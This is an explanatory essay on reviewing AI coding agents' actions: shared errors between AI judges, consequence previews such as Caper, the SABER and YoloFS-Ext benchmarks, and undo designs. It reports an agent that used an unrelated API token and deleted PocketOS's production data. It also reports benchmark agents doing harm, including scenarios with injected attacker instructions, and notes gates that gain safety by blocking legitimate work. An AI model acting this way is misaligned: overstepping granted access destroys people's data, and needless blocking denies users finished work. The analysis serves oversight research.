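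A judge that checks an answer by working out its own will approve a mistake if it gets the same wrong answer, but if it gets a different wrong answer it will still object, and someone may then find the error. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, models less accurate than that one scored too high, in some cases especially those from the same company.

More accurate models made more similar errors. Among the 71 models, agreement was about 5.5 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, but only 2.2 points higher when both models came from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. They compared only models from different developers and used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone.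 If this trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of those that remain.

Part of the trend could come from errors in the answer key, since accurate models that agree on the right answer would then seem to share an error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looked for such faults in a different task, estimating rough quantities. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. The average errors of different models on the same questions still correlated at 0.6 or more.

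Reviewing work is different from taking an exam, however. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models approve or reject work that was known to be good or bad. The models cast 174,384 votes on claims to be checked against evidence, solutions to maths problems, short programs and answers to trick questions. Among open-weight models from different families (groups of related models, such as Llama 3), the average correlation between errors was about 0.6.

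This is a latent correlation, which treats each vote as the visible result of an underlying score, and it is larger than r. For two judges who each err in 10% of cases, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.32. The second judge would then miss about 39% of the first one's errors, well below 55% but still far above 10%. Asking the same model again was nearly useless as a second opinion, since the median latent correlation between repeated runs was 1.00.

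The largest collection of AI reviews in real use provides little evidence about shared errors. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 proposed code changes that an AI agent wrote and an AI product reviewed. The same product did both in 208,145 of them, as when GitHub's Copilot reviews code it wrote. A different product reviewed 45,269, and some changes had both kinds of review.

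Four products reviewed enough of their own code and other code to compare. Three of them left 58–65% more comments, on average, on their own code, mostly because a few changes drew very many comments. This gives no sign that products go easy on their own code, but a reviewer can leave many comments about style and still miss an important fault. The public records don't show which changes contained faults or which model each product was running, so Selvanayagam and Ghaleb can't tell how often the code's author and reviewer missed the same fault. They propose planting known faults in realistic code changes and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the code's author, a related model or an unrelated one. A company could run that test on its own agent and reviewer.

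### The same context, the same model or the same missing fact

Two judges may make the same mistake because they read the same misleading context, learned the same habits in training, or both lack a fact that would change the answer, and each cause has a different remedy.

Suppose the agent has deleted thirty branches and noted early in the session that report-v1 is unused. If it later checks its own plan, the note is already in its context as an established fact. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) isolates the effect of this kind of context by presenting the same error either in a model's own answer or as outside input. The models often left the error in their own answer but corrected it when it came from outside, a "blind spot" that averaged 64.5%.

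Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, since the model and the error were the same. Making the model continue with a word like "But" or "However" also led to corrections. The paper traces the problem to training texts, which seldom show writers interrupting themselves to fix an error. The average covers 14 models not specially trained in step-by-step reasoning, so it is probably too high for current models, which interrupt themselves far more often.

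*Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends the natural remedy, which is to review work in a new session, where the model sees it as someone else's. Auto mode's removal of the agent's explanations, the independent double-check in hospitals and the newcomer in a nuclear control room serve the same purpose.

A new session still contains the user's request, which can mislead every reviewer in the same way. For example, "Tidy up the old branches" suggests that the old branches are clutter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this point about groups of reviewers of any size, whose members all judge the work against a specification they didn't write and can't question.

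A new session also doesn't change the model's habits. If the model has learned to treat eight months without changes as proof that a branch is abandoned, it will probably do so again, while a model with different habits might not.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* with 37 models that solved problems from nine benchmarks and judged their own and each other's solutions. They measured the benefit of judging as the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the share of all solutions that are correct. If a model solves 60% of the problems, and 75% of the solutions the judge accepts are correct, the benefit is 15 percentage points. The benefit was smallest when models judged their own solutions, somewhat larger when they judged other models in their family, and largest when they judged models from other families. The more a model's solutions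 resembled the judge's own, the more of its wrong solutions the judge accepted.

Training in reasoning made models better at solving problems and at judging answers from other model families, but more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving the problem, so a separate check by the same model mostly repeats one that missed the error. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers by the Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

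Judges also favour models that resemble them. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B graded free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges still favoured similar models after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. This is only a correlation, because it is hard to make a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

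Using a different model as the second judge removes only part of the shared error. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to twelve models and simulated majority votes among their programs. Votes among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all three.

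The evidence on whether model family matters is mixed. Li and Hai found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs once they had adjusted for ability and type of task, and neither did *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. One possible explanation is that the models in Li and Hai's experiment judged material from existing datasets, so they had no chance to favour solutions written in their own way. The models in Lu and colleagues' experiment did have that chance, as does an agent's reviewer. This is a reason to choose a reviewer from another family, though a model from a different company is not necessarily independent.

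A fresh context or a different model doesn't help if the deciding fact is missing. Nothing in the repository shows that the billing program reads report-v1, so a new session, another company's model, or a panel of ten models would mostly reach the same conclusion as the agent. The average r might be 0.3, but it is close to 1 in cases like this one.

The results for different tasks fit this explanation. Lu and colleagues found that judges helped most with mathematics and logic puzzles and little when the answer depended on recalling a fact. A judge can check a finished Sudoku from the grid alone, but checking a statement about chemistry requires knowledge of chemistry, which the second model may lack if the first did. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of research on self-correction, likewise concludes that models can correct themselves when reliable outside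 feedback is available.

The table applies this to the deletion of report-v1.

| Why both judges are wrong | Fresh context | Different model | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read the agent's early note that the branch is unused | Removes the note | Helps little if the model reads the same note | Can contradict the note |
| Both learned that eight months without changes means a dead branch | Leaves the habit in place | Helps in part | Shows that the rule fails here |
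| Neither knows about the billing program | No effect | No effect | Reveals the nightly use |

New evidence is useful in every row. A different model may help indirectly if it is more likely to look for that evidence.

### A strong reviewer or an independent one

An engineer might object that this overstates the value of independence, and that a much better reviewer is worth having even if it shares some of the agent's errors. The formula supports this objection. Suppose the agent misjudges 10% of cases, and the engineer can choose between two reviewers. One is weak but independent, with q = 30% and r = 0, and the other is strong but correlated, with q = 2% and r = 0.3.

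The weak reviewer misses 30% of the agent's errors. The strong reviewer and the agent are both wrong in 0.2% + 0.3 × 4.2%, or about 1.5%, of all cases, so the strong reviewer misses about 15% of the agent's errors. Even with the highest possible correlation, it would still miss fewer than the weak one, because it is wrong in only 2% of cases and so can share at most a fifth of the agent's errors. The weak reviewer would also object to 30% of the agent's correct decisions, compared with about 0.6% for the strong one.

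In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), adding weaker judges to a strong one made the result worse. The best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of fifteen models got only 84.3%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and often outvoted the others.

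Weak reviewers can find many errors if they are strict. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small models given a varied set of prompts could detect the vast majority of reasoning errors, but also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. An agent with such a reviewer would spend much of its time dealing with false blocks.

So a strong reviewer is usually the better choice, but it has to be good at catching this particular agent's errors. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. A company that uses its best model as both agent and reviewer may therefore catch fewer errors than the reviewer's general test scores suggest.

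The 2% in the example also holds only if the reviewer has the facts it needs. Suppose that 40 of every 100 of the agent's errors depend on a usage record that the agent never opened. A strong reviewer without the record might catch 95% of the other 60 errors, which is 57, and miss 43. A weaker reviewer that reads the record and catches 70% of all the errors would miss only 30. A strong reviewer that reads the record and catches 95% of all the errors would miss 5.

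## Running the command first and judging its effects

A reviewer that lacks a fact it needs to judge a command can sometimes get it by letting the command run. The system saves its state, runs the command and reports what changed, and the reviewer then decides whether to keep the change. A consequence preview is any report of an action's effects, observed or predicted, that comes before the action is final.

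Caper, which researchers at Singapore Management University released in October 2026, produces observed previews of coding agents' shell commands. *Shall We Approve?* describes the system and compares it with six others.

### One command in two projects

Suppose a user asks an agent to remove a project's build files and recompile it, and the agent proposes the usual command, `make clean && make`. What `make clean` deletes depends on the project's Makefile, a file that lists the steps each such command runs. One project's Makefile might delete only the build folder, which the next compilation recreates, while another's might delete the source code and the repository's history.

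The agent has the same intention in both projects, but in the second it is wrong about what the command will delete. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command gets the same input in both cases. It could open the Makefile, but the Makefile may call a script that calls another script, and the second script may run a compiled program whose source code is missing.

Caper handles each command in six steps:

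1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network off and holds back the output, so the agent can't act on it yet.
3. A tracing program records the files the command opens, the processes it starts and the connections it attempts. Caper also compares the project's files before and after the run.
4. Caper condenses all this into a short effects report.
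5. A separate model reads the user's request, the session so far, the command and the effects report, and allows or blocks the command.
6. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changed container and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The fourth step matters because most of a raw trace is noise, such as the loading of software libraries. The effects report keeps lasting file changes, attempted connections, output, and reads of protected files such as stored passwords. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. In one test, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the trace.

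Caper keeps the result of the trial, so an allowed command runs only once. An ordinary dry run can be out of date by the time the real command runs, or it can be based on a false record of the system, as Grigorev's first Terraform plan was.

In one test, the user asked the agent to update a database with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command. Under Caper, the effects report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the reviewer blocked the command because of possible data loss. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the update the user needed.

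### Agent mistakes in SABER

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the first of the two benchmarks, placed 13 models in 716 small software projects and judged harm by the commands each model ran and what had changed by the end. The tasks cover three scenarios, including scenario A, where a file or a tool's output contains an attacker's instructions, and scenario C, where the project contains a warning that makes a reasonable request unsafe.

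Scenario B is the closest to a mistaken intention. There is no attacker, the request is reasonable, and the agent can choose between a safe method and a risky one. For example, a user asks the agent to clear old files of the project web-preview from a shared computer. The first tool moves only that project's files into quarantine, but the agent has to read some notes before using it. The second needs only the project's name, but it deletes the cached files of every project. Claude Opus 4.6 used the first tool, and DeepSeek-R1 used the second.

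Excluding runs in which they failed or refused needlessly, the models did harm in 68.3% of scenario B runs. The benchmark labels 82.8% of these harmful runs as cases of a misunderstood task, meaning the model had not worked out the constraint or the safe path. The labels are rough, since they also attribute 64 of the 1,449 harmful runs to injected instructions, although this scenario contains none.

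Caper's developers used the 682 SABER tasks that need only a shell, of which 174 belong to scenario B. The agent in the main comparison was GLM-5.3-Flash. It did harm in 19.7% of tasks without approval, 14.8% under auto mode and 6.7% under Caper. (GLM-5.3-Flash seems to be a fairly careful model, since DeepSeek-V3.2 did harm in 52.7% of tasks without approval.)

The developers had also corrected SABER's scoring rules, which could, for instance, count a search for the text "scp" as running scp, a program that copies files to other computers. They found such errors by auditing their own runs, and that approach might have favoured their system. But Caper also did best under the original rules, with 9.0% against 16.0% for auto mode.

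When Caper prevented harm, the agent often still did not finish the task. The agent safely completed 57.4% of tasks without approval, but only 48.6% under Caper. The share in which it declined or stopped to ask before doing harm rose from 9.1% to 19.1%, and the share in which it did no harm but also didn't finish, decline or ask rose from about 14% to about 26%. Caper blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks, compared with 48.6% for auto mode.

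*Shall We Approve?* breaks down its results by type of harm but not by scenario. Caper did very well against unsafe code changes, cutting harm from 16.7% of tasks to 2.6%. On tasks about destroying data, it cut harm from 27.3% to 14.3%, no better than auto mode's 13.0%, and on tasks about deleting files, from 14.9% to 10.6%. These last two groups each have fewer than 90 tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain. The gains may be smaller there because users often want something deleted, so seeing a deletion doesn't show whether it is wrong.

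### Why each dangerous task has a harmless twin

SABER can't be used to measure how many of Caper's blocks were false, because nearly every task contains a trap. Caper's developers therefore built a second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, with 102 dangerous tasks and a harmless version of each.

In a dangerous task, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. The tool may be a readable script, a Makefile that calls a script, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. The task's harmless twin has the same request, command and project files, and differs only in the tool's code, which does no damage. If a reviewer blocks the tool's command in the twin, that block is therefore a false positive.

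Twins also help identify a reviewer that catches harmful commands only by being strict. If the reviewer reads exactly the same thing in both tasks, it will block the same share of each, apart from chance. Its false-block rate then equals the share of harmful commands it catches, so its miss rate and false-block rate add up to 100%. Making it stricter lowers the miss rate and raises the false-block rate by the same amount.

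The results come close to this prediction. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the same command in 3.9% of the twins. Two other reviewers that judge the text also blocked equal shares of both, 2.0% for one reviewer and 8.8% for the other. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and its counterpart in 1.0% of the twins (one twin).

Harm occurred in 71.6% of the dangerous tasks without approval, 62.7% under auto mode and 7.8% under Caper. The fairest comparison replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code and kept the agent and the reviewing model the same. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. The reviewing model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode rates don't reflect its usual Claude model, though a different model would still have had no record of what the tool did.

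The 1.0% figure covers only the command that starts the tool. Caper blocked at least one command in about half of the 204 tasks, including roughly 20 in which it blocked only other commands. A user would therefore notice more interruptions than they would expect from that figure.

### What observation adds to prediction

A reviewer could avoid the trial run by having a model read the tool's code and predict what the tool will do. The developers tested this on YoloFS-Ext with the same reviewing model. In the table, "dialogue" means the user's request, the session so far and the proposed command.

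| What the reviewer had | Dangerous tasks harmed | Twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Dialogue and observed effects, without changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Weaker reviewer, dialogue only | 25.5% | 53.9% |
| Weaker reviewer, dialogue and observed effects | 33.3% | 4.9% |

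When the reviewer saw only the dialogue, it prevented much of the harm by blocking too readily, and it also blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins. Showing it predicted effects reduced the harm further but didn't reduce the false blocks. Showing it observed effects removed nearly all the false blocks. Harm occurred in four tasks with predicted effects and eight with observed effects, but each task was run only once, so this difference doesn't show that prediction is safer.

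The predicting model followed references from file to file, up to three levels deep, but it couldn't read compiled programs. With its predictions, the reviewer blocked every twin that used a compiled program and about half of the twins whose scripts the model could read. According to the developers, this happened because a prediction leaves the reviewer uncertain. A model that predicts a script will change only the build folder may have missed something, so a record of every file that changed is much better evidence that the script changed nothing else.

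So the main contribution of observation was to let the reviewer approve commands, which matters most where the threshold for blocking is low.

When the effects report left out the changed lines, harmful overwrites rose from 3 to 10, while harmful deletions went from 5 to 4. Without those lines, the report still lists a deleted file as deleted, but it shows an overwritten file only as one whose size has changed, which also happens when a tool does something useful.

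The weaker reviewer blocked far fewer twins when it had the effects report, but it let through harm in 8 more of the 102 tasks, an increase that may be partly chance. A likely reason for both changes is that approving a twin only requires seeing that the report contains nothing unexpected, while blocking a dangerous command requires recognising that a particular change, such as a line of source code replaced by a comment, isn't part of deploying a website. Without the report, the reviewer blocked many commands out of general suspicion, including some dangerous ones. With it, the reviewer approved more commands of both kinds.

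Showing the reviewer less of the dialogue did not worsen the results in this benchmark. When the reviewer saw only the command and the observed effects, harm was 1.0% and it blocked no twins. This can't hold in general, because every damaged file in the benchmark is one that the request neither names nor produces, so a reviewer can spot the damage without knowing the request. In ordinary work, the user may have asked for the same file to be deleted.

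### Showing the effects to the agent instead

YoloFS, the filesystem introduced in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, also observes effects, but shows them to the agent that proposed the command. It holds all changes in a staging area. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files created, changed or deleted, and can restore the files to an earlier state. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them.

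In the original test, Claude Code ran 11 routine commands that did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, it failed on 10 and stopped to ask the user about the other. With YoloFS, it undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks without being told to look for it. For example, when a code style checker deleted two files, the agent noted that this was unusual for such a tool and undid the deletions.

The results were less favourable on the 102 dangerous tasks of YoloFS-Ext, where 35.3% of runs with YoloFS ended in harm. Harm occurred in only 3 of the 66 runs in which the agent reverted something, but in 33 of the 36 in which it reverted nothing. Seeing the effects helped a great deal when the agent took them as a sign of trouble, but it failed to do so in about a third of the runs.

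Only 22.5% of these tasks ended with the work safely done, compared with 60.8% under Caper. Caper's developers conclude that a judge outside the agent has to assess the change before it is final. An outside judge has an advantage because the agent compares the list of changes with its own idea of what the command was for. However, the experiment changed several things at once. GLM-5.3-Flash judged its own work under YoloFS, while GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge under Caper, and a stronger judge could explain part of the gap.

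The test also scored the staged files before the user reviewed them, although YoloFS relies on that final review. So in those 35.3% of tasks, the user would still have had to notice the damage. Damage is easier to notice in a list of actual changes than in a permission prompt, but the user would be reading the list at the end of a long session.

On SABER, 21.2% of tasks still ended in harm with a reproduction of YoloFS, about the same as with no approval at all (19.7%). YoloFS's developers point out that nobody can recall a password once it has been sent. The real YoloFS partly addresses this by asking the user, by default, before a program opens files in the home directory, and by letting the user permanently deny access to a path. The reproduction left this out and blocked nothing.

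Asking users about files instead of commands also reduced the number of prompts. On 112 simple file tasks in the original study, Claude Code on its own needed 0.9 user decisions per task and succeeded on 98% of the tasks. With YoloFS, it needed 0.4 decisions per task and succeeded on 99%.

### Seconds and dollars

On SABER, Caper's reviewer took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about as long as the same model took without an effects report. The snapshot, tracing and file comparison added about half a second to an allowed command. Blocking a command added about 1.5 seconds because Caper had to restore the container. With roughly ten reviewed commands per task, the wait comes to around 40 seconds.

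The models cost $0.019 per task in total, compared with $0.017 for the same arrangement without observed effects and $0.006 for the agent alone. Most of the cost therefore comes from the second model. A company that already pays for a second model could add observation for about $0.002 per task.

The test projects were small, though, and saving the state of a large running system could take much longer. The agent's work also has to be something that can run inside a container.

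### Effects that nobody can rehearse

Restoring a container can't undo a payment or an email, because these effects happen on someone else's computer, so Caper switches off the network during the trial run. The effects report still lists each attempted connection, with its destination and the files the program had read beforehand. This works well for a script that tries to send a password to an unknown address, since the attempt alone is suspicious.

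This approach works badly for operations on remote systems. If an agent ran `terraform destroy` under Caper, the requests would never reach AWS. The effects report would show failed connections to a service the user wanted the agent to use, but it wouldn't show a deleted database, because the database isn't in the container. The reviewer could block the command for lack of evidence, but the report wouldn't identify which database was at risk. If the reviewer allowed the command, the agent would receive only an error message.

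Caper's developers suggest routing the network traffic to a program that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. A reviewer could then see which database the agent was about to delete or how much it was about to pay. But any later step that depends on the answer may go differently than it would with the real service. Downloads are easier to handle because a downloaded package stays inside the container, and the rollback removes it.

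Hu and colleagues also simulate network services in SABER and name this as a limitation, so neither benchmark measures damage to real remote systems, the kind Grigorev suffered.

Even for local work, a trial run shows only one execution, and a program that depends on the date or detects the sandbox may do something else later. Caper also reviews only shell commands and leaves file edits to the harness, as auto mode does, so an agent could still overwrite a settings file without a trial.

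### Previews that a model imagines

Where a trial run is impossible, a language model can predict the command's effects. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues presented ToolEmu, in which a model simulates the tools so that researchers can look for risky behaviour without real consequences. *Shall We Approve?* notes that the model's prediction of what a tool will do may differ from what the tool's code does.

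Researchers later used the same idea while agents were working, and called the predicting model a world model. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a web agent that is about to click "Purchase". A world model first describes the page that would probably follow. If that page contains an error or an unintended charge, the agent can change its plan before clicking.

Early models were bad at predicting the effects of their actions. *Web Agents with World Models* (2024) gave them a web page, an action and two possible next pages, and they could not reliably pick the right one. They chose better actions when they knew the true outcome of each option, so accurate predictions would have been useful. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) used predicted outcomes in a procedure called WebDreamer. The agent proposes several actions, a model simulates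 each one and scores the result, and the agent carries out the action with the best score.

Picking the best of several bad actions can still do harm. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) therefore adds a judge model that explains what is wrong with the simulated outcomes, and the agent then proposes new actions. The system simulates only one step ahead.

Some harm appears only after an action's immediate result. In *SafePred*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that sets up a project and changes the computer's own version of Python to get the code running. The project works, but other software that relied on the old version breaks. Their system uses a world model to predict both the immediate result of an action and its likely effect on the rest of the task, checks both against written safety rules, and has the agent plan again if it finds a risk.

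On the benchmark OS-Harm, the share of tasks in which the agent kept to the rules rose from 87% to 99%, and the share it completed rose from 22% to 35%. There is less evidence on delayed harm, where compliance rose from 93.2% to 100%. If that group had 44 tasks, as the percentages imply, the gain is three tasks. A general safety instruction also raised compliance to 100%, but the agent then completed almost nothing.

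A larger test in November 2026 was less encouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on office-style digital tasks and simulated household tasks. In one condition, the agent could ask for a prediction. In another, a gate checked each eligible action and blocked those with a predicted violation.

On the digital tasks, the gate raised the safety scores of all four models by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Optional predictions raised the scores slightly for two models and lowered them for the other two. On the household tasks, the gate helped one model considerably and made another worse. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) on the digital tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household ones. In separate tests, the world models missed more risks when they had to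 predict further ahead.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the predictions. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, by another 3.5 points but lowered its task completion by 10.5. When they completely inverted the predictions, safety reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. At least part of the safety gain evidently came from obstructing the agent, regardless of what the predictions contained. Researchers who evaluate an agent without harmless twins can easily mistake this obstruction for foresight.

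They also tried replacing the predictions with the results of a sandbox run. The safety score barely changed (84.7, compared with 85.1 for ordinary predictions), but completion fell from 82.4 to 78.3. This need not contradict Caper's result, because the tests measure different things. Caper's advantage over prediction was fewer false blocks on twins, and this test has no twins. The safety score here also measures whether the agent stays within rules about tools, resources and information, which a reviewer can often judge from the action itself. The sandbox checked one action at a time, and violations still occurred later in the task.

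In most of these experiments with imagined previews, the same model proposed the action and predicted its effects, so a false belief could shape both. A prediction shaped by that belief makes the agent more confident without giving it new information. In one run, the agent received a prediction of zero risk and went ahead without checking anything else.

### When the preview is right and the change is wrong

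In the original YoloFS test, Claude Code accepted the hidden damage in 3 of the 11 tasks even though it had a correct list of the changes. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. In another, an installation script replaced the project's settings with standard ones, which the agent considered "safe and expected for a dependency installation".

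Both conclusions are plausible, because some deployment scripts do remove the files they have copied, and whether this one should have depends on what the user wanted to keep. YoloFS-Ext excludes 39 possible tasks in which a tool copies files and then deletes the originals, because the request itself concerned those files. This was reasonable, since a benchmark needs clear answers. To check the remaining tasks, two models from different companies were given the tools' complete code and all the file changes, and they judged the tasks correctly in all 1,224 attempts. The 7.8% therefore applies to damage that is easy to recognise once seen.

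The branch report-v1 is a harder case than any of these. If the agent deletes it under Caper, the effects report will correctly show that the branch is gone and nothing else has changed, which fits both the agent's plan and the user's request. The trace can't reveal that the billing program needs the branch, because that program doesn't read it while the command runs. The reviewer would have to know this from another source.

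## Making actions undoable

If no reviewer knows that the billing program needs the report-v1 branch, the company will find out the next morning, after the nightly billing run has failed. The mistake does little harm if someone can still restore the branch. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the production database in April 2026. The founder raised the alarm within ten minutes, but the deletion had no undo.

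### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane describes what happened on Friday 24 April. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

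The agent looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent then sent a single request that, in nine seconds, deleted the production data and the backups that Railway kept in the same volume.

On Saturday, people arrived at car-rental counters to collect vehicles, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping his customers rebuild later bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

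Crane asked the agent why it did this, and he presents its answer as a written confession. The answer lists the rules the agent broke and states that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model generated this answer after the event, in reply to a question that presupposed a fault, and a model can write a fitting explanation whether or not it describes what led to the command. The agent may plausibly have guessed this, since it was working in staging, and such a guess would make the deletion a mistake in Reason's sense. The request and the token are firmer evidence because Railway's account confirms both.

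Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway recovered the database and PocketOS has all its data back. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway hasn't said which copy it restored. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and the deletion made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. The data could have come from either. Crane couldn't have started the recovery himself, and more than thirty hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

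Railway already let customers recover a volume for 48 hours after deleting it in the website's dashboard, but a deletion through the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. Another customer had lost a volume through the API eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum, an employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and began delaying backup deletion. It promised to make clearer what each token could do. Crane had complained that every Railway token could do everything. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but Railway's setup steps steered users towards the broadest one.

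### Finding out afterwards

A reviewer has to recognise a mistake before the command runs, usually with little more information than the agent had. Undo works even if the agent and the reviewer both miss the mistake, as long as someone notices the damage before the undo window closes. A customer's complaint or a crashed program can be enough to reveal it. Crane could see that his database was missing without understanding Railway's storage any better than the agent did.

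Undo can help only if someone traces the harm to the action before the undo window closes. For PocketOS, that took a few minutes, so a 48-hour window would have been long enough. But suppose the agent deletes report-v1 at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the billing run fails that night, and the billing team investigates at 9 a.m. on Monday. By then 63 hours have passed, and a 48-hour window has closed. If the billing program ran once a month, the window would have to be longer than a month.

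### Four kinds of undo

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed deletion | The system marks an object as deleted and removes it only after a set time | Covers only deletions, and only those that go through the delayed route |
| Snapshot and rollback | The system saves its whole state and can return to it | Rolling back also discards everything that happened since |
| Versioning | The system keeps earlier versions of each object, so a user can restore one without touching the rest | Covers only the objects it tracks |
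| Compensating action | A new action offsets the old one, as a refund offsets a payment | Restores the old situation only in part |

Delayed deletion is the simplest way to make an action undoable. Abdelwahab describes Railway's version as a background job that calculates a removal date, marks the volume and waits. But it protects only volumes, and an agent can destroy data without deleting the volume that holds it. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad asks Railway for help after a command deleted tables inside a database. The volume was still there, so Railway had no volume deletion to cancel.

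Snapshots cover more kinds of damage, but restoring one can erase later changes. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent's tool edit a file, and a second writer then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved file erased the second writer's work in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both writers had changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

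The same thing happens in databases. If an agent creates a table by mistake and someone then adds a row to it, deleting the table restores the database to its exact original state but loses the row. PocketOS probably had a similar problem. Its customers had been working on the three-month-old copy for a day or more when Railway recovered the original, so someone presumably had to combine the two.

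Compensating actions offset effects that cannot simply be reversed. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces the idea to sagas, a database technique from 1987 in which each step of a long process has a matching step that offsets it. A refund returns the customer's money, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime, and the seller may lose the card fee.

A compensating action can also go wrong. An agent might send a refund, receive no confirmation because the connection failed, and send it again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, UndoBench, in which retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. Services can prevent this by giving each request a unique key and ignoring repeats.

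Few public reports of undo in real use describe a full recovery. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) graded the evidence on recovery features in 50 agent systems. Of 128 reports of real use, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. For rollback, only one report in 15 described a full recovery. Most of the evidence comes from issue trackers, where people write when something has broken, so these figures are not failure rates.

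When a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own uncommitted work. In another agent, Kilo Code, the revert function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. None of the 38 coding harnesses and other agent platforms in use offered compensating actions for what an agent had done in outside systems.

### GoEX, an early design built around undo

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *GoEX* that people should judge an agent's action by its results instead of reading the code beforehand, though they concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. Because this review happens after the action, their system needs two protections, which they call undo and damage confinement.

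GoEX pairs each action with a reverse action that undoes it. When an agent calls an online service, GoEX looks for the reverse call in a table. If the table has none, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked, so the model should be wrong at most once for each kind of call. The reverse call must undo only the original action. To reverse the sending of a Slack message, for example, it must delete that message and no others. Developers can also fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the actions listed there.

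GoEX gives users two ways to undo changes to databases and files. In the first, a model writes both the command and its reverse, and GoEX tests the pair on a copy. For a database, the copy is a miniature version that the model also writes. The second is versioning, in which GoEX keeps a database change pending until the user accepts or cancels it, and tracks files with the version-control program Git. Versioning firmly guarantees that changes can be undone, but it is slower, and other users of the database may have to wait.

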